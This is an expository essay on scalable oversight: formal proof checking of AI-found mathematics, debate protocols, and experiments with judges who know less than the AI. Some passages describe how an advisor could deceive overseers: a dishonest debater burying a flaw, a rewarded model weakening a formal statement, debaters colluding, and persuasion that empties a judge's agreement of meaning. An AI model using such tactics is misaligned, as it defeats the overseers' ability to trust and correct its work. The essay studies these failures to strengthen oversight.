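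The same idea works for calculations too long for the overseer to carry out. Suppose the advisor says that exactly three of the four ways to set *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 make the formula "*x* or *y*" true. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the claim is that its four values add up to 3. An overseer who does not want to add them up can proceed as follows:

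1. Ask for the sum over both values of *y*, as a formula in *x*. The honest answer is *x* + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as claimed.
2. Choose a random number for *x*, say 5. The formula gives 6, so the advisor is now committed to a total of 6 when *x* is 5.
3. Ask for the expression at *x* = 5, as a formula in *y*. The honest answer is 5 − 4*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
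4. Choose a random number for *y*, say 3. The formula gives −7, and the overseer calculates directly that 5 + 3 − 15 is also −7.

An advisor who claims that the total is 4 has to begin with a false formula, such as 2*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the lines for the false and true formulas cross at *x* = 0. If the overseer chooses 5, the advisor must defend a total of 11 in the next round, when the true total is 6. Unless the advisor is lucky with one of the random numbers, the direct calculation at the end will expose the lie.

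With two variables, this saves no work. With 100 variables, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations to add up, but the questioning takes only 100 rounds. Suppose the formula is a list of conditions, with each variable appearing in at most three of them, and the overseer draws from a billion numbers. A false claim then has less than one chance in three million of going undetected. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE).

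These methods require almost no trust in the advisor, but they have two limitations. The advisor must be able to do the calculation, which in the last example might take 10<sup>30</sup> steps, and somebody must first state the question as exact mathematics.

### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026, mathematicians got a certificate in the form of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao explains the conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. A polynomial map turns a list of *n* numbers into another such list using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

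Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media, in a post that Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes in its title. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model Claude Fable 5. Baez (2026) gives the map, which turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- *y*²(3*xy* + 4)(*xy* + 1) + *z*(*xy* + 1)³
- 3*xy*²(3*xy* + 4) + 3*xz*(*xy* + 1)² + *y*
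- 2*x* − *x*³*z* − 3*x*²*y*

The check has two parts. The determinant must be constant, and computer algebra quickly confirms that it is −2 everywhere. The map must also send two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to undo, and anyone can confirm that it does using arithmetic with fractions.

| Point | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
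| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4 | −27/8 + 39/8 − 12/8 = 0 | 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0 |

Mathematicians had been trying to settle the conjecture since 1939, and Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this map. Yet people could check it without judging the model's reliability or motives, or understanding where the map came from. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in the proof-checking system Isabelle, and others published checks in Lean, another such system, on the day of the announcement. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, later explained why the map contains the combinations of variables that it does, but did not explain its coefficients.

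Most new results do not come with such a short check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which only 78 (21%) are answered by a counterexample. Most of the rest are general proofs, which experts might need months to read.

### What a proof checker does

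A proof checker does most of that reading. The advisor writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, dividing it into steps so small that a program (in Lean, the kernel) can test each one against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models, because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The checker will reject an invalid proof, and the model will have to try again. The overseer has to trust a small program instead of an AI system that nobody fully understands.

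The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, shows how fast this can be. It implies, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only briefly. According to 杨, OpenAI obtained a proof for all dimensions on October 18, 2026, and finished a Lean version the next day. The result also settles two other central problems of analysis, the Kakeya and restriction conjectures.

The same month, the company Axiom Math published a formal version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which people had already accepted. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, somewhat as the periodic table lists the chemical elements. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an original proof of about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, Axiom's staff, directing dozens of AI agents, produced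 43.1 million lines of Lean. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, who directs a major formalization effort, calls the company's work impressive.

The work exposed mistakes that human readers had missed. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces this problem to a 1986 argument by the mathematician Walter, in which a key step fails for one group. Two group theorists, Lyons and Solomon, helped the company repair the gap with a new theorem that builds on Solomon's 1976 work. The faulty step had been in print for 40 years, so the computer's check was stricter here than the experts' had been.

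noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains what an overseer who receives such a proof still has to inspect in the release. Lean lets an author mark an unproved gap with the word "sorry", add new axioms, or use a shortcut that relies on more than the kernel. A program can search for all of these, and other people can run the proof through an independent kernel. A person still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it expresses the result described in its title.

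### Proving the wrong thing

A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions, but not that these are the ones the overseer had in mind. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of programs that translate mathematics into Lean. The benchmark included a deliberately false claim: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One program translated the claim with *x* as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition. Lean would therefore accept a proof of the translated claim, even though the original is false.

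Tolmach and Klaus report that all the specially trained translators in the benchmark made silent changes of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements made them most often. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level statements as well formed, but only 60.5% of the agent's statements were faithful to the original.

Training may also lead an advisor to get the statement wrong, because if finished proofs are rewarded, weakening the statement may be the easiest way to earn the reward. But in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, engineers used the AI system Claude to verify the mathematics behind the company's VEIL protocol, and never caught it taking a shortcut that would have compromised the result. When a mistake in the definitions had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version that the paper claimed. The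 engineers still had to check by hand that the formal statements matched what they intended, which for a full protocol can mean reading a thousand lines.

Still, reading the statement usually takes much less work than reading the proof. The classification theorem fits in one sentence: a finite simple group must be a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a group of Lie type or one of 26 exceptions. A reader also has to check the definitions of those terms, since defining one family too broadly would make the theorem easier to prove. But the reader can ignore nearly all of the 43.1 million lines. The overseer can also ask the advisor for certificates about the statement itself. Asking for one value of *x* that meets the condition would have exposed the error in the powers-of-three example.

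Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release four days after it came out, when checking had barely begun. They found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs from the whole release and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

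Even a faithful statement with a valid proof may not give the overseer everything they wanted. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that one of the AI-written papers explains routine matters at length but buries its main idea. He adds that the Lean proof gives no understanding. That is acceptable to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not to a researcher who hopes to use the proof's ideas elsewhere.

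### Software that cannot crash

Saying exactly what to prove is often harder outside mathematics. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a large test of this approach on widely used software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

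Developers usually look for such bugs by running a program on huge numbers of random inputs, a method called fuzz testing. Even at a billion tests a second, trying every 16-byte input would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years, but a proof can cover all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover every input under 64 megabytes. For any such input, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check.

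The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. They apply only to 239 entry points, the test programs through which data enter the libraries, so an application that uses a library in another way may still crash. They also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and don't cover real hardware that departs from it. They rule out crashes but not wrong results, so a library that read every date as January 1 could still satisfy them.

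That narrowness also made the project feasible. Nearly everyone wants software not to crash, so one general property can be used for all 123 libraries. To prove that a library does its job, someone would have to write down what that job is. Tolmach and Klaus describe seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires, but the specification alone took experts years to write.

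If an AI system also writes the specification, the specification may describe a different program. One research team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and received essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The model passed every check, but Tolmach and Klaus write that it "had little to do with Etcd". Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into a formal model by fixed rules, or at least running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

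### Debate

Most advice cannot be put into Lean. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to extend the advantage of checking to informal questions. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One breaks its argument into parts, the other picks a part to dispute, and they repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. If an argument has a million steps and each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to isolate a single step.

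*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the author traces the function to defend it. The critic then disputes one step, which calls an outside library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to look up which version is in use, not understand the rest of the program.

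The 2018 proposal included a proof that watching such a debate could let a judge with little computing power settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone. The proof assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one can always find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what is now called the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when the debaters' computing power is limited.

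Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number, which could take longer than the age of the universe. The honest debater has to guess, and will almost certainly follow a branch of the argument that contains no error.

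The judge cannot solve this by siding with a critic who is sure that a flaw exists but cannot find it, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any argument too long to examine in full. Barnes ran into this problem in debate experiments. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found a form of debate in which an efficient honest debater can always win, but it requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the computer program, that would mean documenting how every piece of the code works.

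### Estimating instead of locating the flaw

The 2025 protocol lets the critic express uncertainty about where the flaw is. A prover, Alice, defends an answer, and an estimator, Bob, gives probabilities:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
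3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains when the difference is in the direction she named and loses when it is in the other.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. When a subclaim is simple enough, a human judges it, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

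Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. He is then certain that her argument fails, although he can't say where. Alice gains only if she finds a subclaim on which he is badly wrong. If she chooses one at random, it will probably be true, and his estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, the next estimate will be off by about one point.

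Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever a dishonest Alice does, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her gains small on average. They also prove that an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed amount against any Bob, but this result requires two assumptions. First, an AI system of Alice's kind must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Second, her argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing, for some reasonably small number ρ.

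In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable. One error at a random step gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong but always breaks the chain, so ρ is 100.

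The protocol will reject an argument that is correct but unstable. That is a safe way to fail, but it excludes many long chains of exact reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for less precise ones.

The guarantee that Bob needs little extra computing power also depends on Alice dividing her argument into few subclaims in each round. The theorem's bound on his work contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training produces one. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of its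 authors later found and corrected.

The theorem concerns average payoffs over many questions. If training succeeds, Alice will answer almost all of them correctly, but a judge who watches one debate gets no guarantee about that answer. The theorem also treats the human verdict in the last round as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem, along with the danger that debaters might hide information in their subclaims. Researchers have also tested debate with human judges, and those experiments help show how reliable human verdicts are.

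### Questions without a short certificate

There is no known way to check some of the advice an overseer would most want both quickly and reliably. Strategic advice is hard to check because a plan has to work against whatever the opponent does. In a board game where the opponent has 30 possible replies at each of ten turns, a complete plan has to cover about 590 trillion sequences of replies. If the game has fixed rules and a limited number of moves, an interactive proof could in principle save the overseer from checking every sequence. But in war or business, nobody can list all the possible moves. An overseer can have a second AI system play the opponent, but if the plan survives, the second system may just have missed the best reply.

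Long-range forecasts differ in how much of the reasoning an overseer can check in advance. The eclipse that Goldman expected over Santa Fe in 2130 follows from well-tested laws of motion, so an astronomer can check the calculation today. Whether a treaty will still be in force in 2050 depends on people who have not yet taken office and events that no accepted law predicts. A proof checker could confirm that a forecast of 70% follows from the advisor's assumptions, but most of the doubt is about the assumptions. Even the treaty's survival would favor a forecast of 70% over one of 50% by only about half a bit of evidence.

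Answers to questions of value can be checked only in part. Suppose a government asks whether it should accept slower economic growth in return for less inequality. An advisor can show which policy follows from a given weighting of growth against equality, and the government can check that reasoning. But the choice of weights is part of the question, and no observation or calculation that all sides accept would show that one choice is correct. Debate could raise considerations the government had missed, but the theory behind it assumes that the human judge answers the smallest questions correctly, and people often disagree about even the smallest questions of value.

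## Experiments with overseers who know less than the AI

The theory of debate assumes that a human judge will answer the last, smallest question correctly. Researchers have tested how well people judge AI systems that know more than they do. These experiments are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways for weaker judges to evaluate the work of stronger AI systems.

### Judges who lack the answer

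Experimenters choose questions that experts can answer and recruit judges who can't. For example, someone with no legal training might decide, with an AI system's help, whether a court would admit a piece of evidence. The experimenters already have a lawyer's answer, so they can score that person's answer. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between the judge's and the expert's. Other experiments create a knowledge gap by hiding information from the judge, such as a story that the AI system has read.

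These experiments need questions with known answers, so they leave out the questions that no expert can answer, which are the ones overseers most want help with. They can measure how often laypeople miss mistakes that experts recognize, but not how often everyone misses a mistake.

The known answers also become less reliable as AI improves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used a database of statements that people had labeled true or false. In an updated version of the paper, they checked 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, disagreed with the label. In 12 of them, the label was wrong or the correct answer was ambiguous.

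### Why deference is the right baseline

Suppose a model answers 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. An overseer who accepts every answer will also be right 75% of the time, with no effort. A method of oversight makes decisions more accurate only if it does better than that, so the overseer must correct more of the model's mistakes than they introduce by rejecting its correct answers. The model gives three correct answers for every wrong one, so the overseer must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, the method beats deference when

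(chance of rejecting a wrong answer) / (chance of rejecting a correct answer) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The required ratio is 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A method that improves decisions with today's models may therefore make decisions worse with more accurate models, even if the judges are as perceptive as before.

Many experiments have used an easier baseline called consultancy, in which one AI system or person argues for an assigned answer that is correct only half the time. A judge who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones would be right 65% of the time with such a consultant, compared with 50% for someone who always defers. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the same judge would be right 67.5% of the time and would do better to defer.

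Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compare methods of oversight in *Confirmation bias* with a baseline called open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses an answer and argues for it. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten this baseline. They did not use a stricter version, in which developers first train the system to convince the judge.

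### Questioning the model

In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online discussed questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Each person got four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

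Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model, and then revised their probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question and could not use outside sources. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking again in a new conversation to see whether its answers conflicted.

Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. They also told half the participants about a £6 bonus for questioning strategies that another AI system could successfully imitate, but this had no detectable effect.

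| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants afterward, without the prepared arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterward, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model, asked directly | 75% |

Talking to the model helped, but participants would have done slightly better by copying its original answers. Across both groups they scored 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had answered wrongly, but their overall score implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 it had answered correctly. They were therefore about twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a correct one. To match the model's score, they needed to be three times as likely.

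Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. If accepting a wrong answer did twice as much harm, a ratio of 1.5 would have been enough to make the participants' judgment worth having. A method can therefore be less accurate than deference and still be useful for catching dangerous mistakes.

The arguments for both answers did not significantly improve participants' overall accuracy, but participants who read them were right more often when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. But Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 with weak AI systems as judges. Participants who read the arguments also trusted the model less in general, and their final probabilities were less accurate on average.

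Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants were right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model simply supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. These skills may not be useful for long, because cross-examination will not expose a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

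### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The second experiment gave the overseers much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. The questions covered similar subjects. In one, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed only in the word for crying.

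For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer written by GPT-4, and gave another probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Participants with this guidance got 73% right, and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with guidance did significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the 39 in the second wave, who got slightly different instructions and $15 extra for each correct answer. The guidance was often poor. Experts reviewed it for the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a layperson find the right answer.

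Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. People with both GPT-4's answer and the internet therefore did about as well as people with only one of them. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show whether seeing the AI's answer held back the most able researchers.

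After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones, but it should have fallen for the wrong ones. Misleading evidence will sometimes make even someone who weighs evidence correctly more confident in a false claim, but their average confidence over many false claims should not rise. The participants' average confidence did rise, which suggests that they misread what they found. The study included 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with unusually misleading sources could have contributed to the increase.

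The conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), includes participants' explanations. Several who found nothing against the AI's answer took that as a reason to believe it. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

An overseer who treats every confirmed detail as strong support for the AI's conclusion will soon become too confident. Suppose a correct answer rests on five true claims, while a wrong answer rests on four true claims and one false one. An overseer who is 75% confident in the answer checks one claim at random and finds that it is true. That would happen 80% of the time even if the answer were wrong, so the overseer's confidence should rise only to 79%. If the false claim would be the one that no website covers, confirming the other four should not change the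 overseer's confidence.

Hiding the AI's answer from the judges may not solve the problem, because they can often guess it. Judges deciding whether an AI system is safe, for instance, will expect it to say that it is, and its competence elsewhere may incline them to agree. Recchia and colleagues propose that other researchers show judges the system's answer first, to test whether a method still works when judges start out biased. They stress that they tested only simple methods and lay judges. The bias may be weaker with stronger methods, such as debates over several rounds, or with expert judges.

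### A second look at an optimistic result

Their results contrast with an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions with help from a language model. These people did better than either the model alone or people working alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found a less encouraging pattern on the questions of factual knowledge. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

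People probably asked more about harder questions, so the pattern in longer conversations does not prove that questioning the model did harm. The pattern was also absent from the 2022 experiment's other task, which asked about stories too long for participants to finish in the time allowed. But the proposed strategy would be enough to explain a gain on factual questions, even if participants had no skill at evaluating the model's answers.

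The accuracy a person adds by correcting a model shrinks as the model improves. Suppose the person knows 20% of the answers for certain and defers on the rest, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to what the person knows. If the model is right 70% of the time, the pair will be right 76% of the time. If the model is right 98% of the time, the person adds only 0.4 percentage points. The person corrects the model only on questions they can already answer, which does not help with the questions they need advice on.

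### Debates and weak teachers

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better after watching a debate than after hearing a single consultant who argued for the correct answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy instead, using weak AI systems as judges, and found that debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Debate made judges more accurate when the overseen model was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

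Other experiments have tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, mistakes included, and found that the strong models usually became more accurate than their teachers. This makes imperfect human judgments more useful for training, but it doesn't give an overseer a way to know which of the strong model's answers are right. The researchers could measure the improvement only because they had the correct answers.

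In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI being overseen. In their debate experiment, two AI systems argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third judged them. On one set of questions, the debaters' ability made little difference to how often they won, while more able judges were right more often. This is encouraging because it suggests that more skillful debaters need not overwhelm a good judge. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

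Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. They took the ratings from a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When two models are 400 points apart, users should prefer the stronger one's answer about ten times out of eleven. From curves fitted to their results, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a 400-point gap, even if the overseer can bridge it in stages using models of intermediate strength.

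A judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. A single verdict that was right 51.7% of the time would multiply the odds in favor of the winning answer by only 1.07. The estimated success rates in the researchers' three other tests of oversight were much lower, between 9.4% and 13.5%, but an overseer acting at random would almost never succeed in those tests, so debate's higher figure does not show that it works better.

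These figures are extrapolations from simple games, and the researchers instructed the models to play their roles. Real systems might argue differently, or the two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Overseers with evidence of their own

Overseers often have some information that the AI lacks. In a 2024 fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues studied how people combine such information with the AI's. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia and were paid for each correct judgment. Before deciding, they saw how likely GPT-4o, then a leading model, thought the statement was to be true. They could look things up online, while the model had no internet access.

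Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

Participants gave the AI's predictions too little influence. Agarwal and colleagues considered two explanations, that participants distrusted the AI or that they trusted their own evidence too much. The second fits the data better. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. To separate the explanations more precisely, the researchers estimated how heavily participants weighted each source, on a scale where both weights should be 1 if the sources are independent. Participants gave the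 AI's prediction a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6.

Suppose true and false statements are equally common. A participant's own research suggests a 70% chance that a statement is true, and the AI independently gives 20%. The odds are 7 to 3 and 1 to 4, which multiply to 7 to 12, or a 37% chance of truth. The participant instead raises their own odds to the power of 1.6 and the AI's to the power of 0.8. The result, (7/3)<sup>1.6</sup> × (1/4)<sup>0.8</sup>, is about 1.28, or a 56% chance of truth, so the participant wrongly calls the statement more likely true than false.

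According to the researchers' model, correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Earlier work by Agarwal and others found the reverse in radiologists, who weighted their own evidence at 0.87, close to the correct value, but the AI's at only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice.

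These participants relied on the AI too little, whereas the freelancers became too confident in its wrong answers. People seem to give too much weight to evidence they have gathered themselves, which may explain both findings, since that evidence can either contradict the AI or appear to confirm it.

### Automating the confident cases

If people do worse than the AI when it is confident, one solution is to let the AI decide those cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage to predict how well different arrangements would work, then tested them on new participants.

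| Who decides | What the human sees | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human, always | No AI prediction | 68.9% |
| Human, always | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI, always | – | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, human otherwise | No AI prediction for the statement | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, human otherwise | AI's probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than having people review all of them. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest made no significant difference. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most uncertain, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

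They then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol and internet access, assuming that people would respond to its predictions as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision with its advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of cases, with people deciding 14% of them, would raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

Under this policy, the overseer defers to the AI on some cases and not others, which requires much less than total trust. But it does require the AI's stated confidence to match how often it is right. Agarwal and colleagues ensured this by adjusting the model's scores against about 42,000 statements with known labels. An overseer could not make the same adjustment for questions that nobody can answer.

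### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

Other experiments confirm that people have trouble telling when to accept advice. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve a judgment only when it contradicts that judgment, and that experts take time to resolve the conflict.

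Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined disagreements between people and AI advisors in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. They were good at resisting bad advice mainly because they resisted most advice that contradicted their own judgment.

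Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either judgment. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining judgments that people had already made without AI advice. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, although it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

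The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. Based on these averages, the second person was also right about 62% of the time, compared with 51% for people who received advice. The method therefore did about as well as always following the AI, though better in some datasets.

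The method would be much less useful to an overseer who knows very little. If the AI is right 77% of the time, its average in these datasets, and both people are guessing, the method will be right only about 64% of the time. In one dataset, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, and the method did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons.

### What a persuaded judge's agreement is worth

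An advisor's persuasiveness also affects how much an overseer can learn from a judge's verdict. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

A judge's agreement with an advisor is evidence that an answer is true only if the judge is more likely to agree with a true answer than with a false one. The same applies to a second expert's endorsement. If 75% of an advisor's answers are true and the judge is equally likely to agree with true and false answers, an answer the judge agrees with still has a 75% chance of being true.

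| Advisor's persuasiveness | Judge accepts a true answer | Judge accepts a false answer | Chance that an accepted answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 80% | 40% | 86% |
| High | 95% | 85% | 77% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 75% |

A judge agrees more often with a more persuasive advisor, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A judge who accepts every answer is deferring, even if they have listened carefully and feel they have checked each one.

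The 2026 result is about persuading people to give to charity, so it doesn't show how often AI systems could convince someone of a false answer about contract law. Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment offers more direct evidence, since judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. But in debates, more persuasive systems led judges to more truthful answers, presumably because each side could expose the other's mistakes.

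To estimate how often judges accept false answers, experimenters can ask an AI system to argue for answers the experimenters know are wrong. But a system trained to be truthful may argue less convincingly for these answers than for its own mistakes. The experiment would then underestimate how often judges accept the system's mistakes, and the judges' agreement would seem to be better evidence that an answer is correct than it is.

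## AI advice whose correctness became known later

Overseers who can act on an AI's advice or test it may learn whether it was right without judging the argument for it. For example, a lab can test whether a protein designed by an AI binds to its target, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI was. How much this helps depends largely on the feedback delay, which is the time between getting advice and learning whether it was correct. An overseer who acts on one answer a week and learns whether each was right a week later will have about 50 results after a year. If the delay is three years, the same overseer will act on more than 150 answers before getting the first result.

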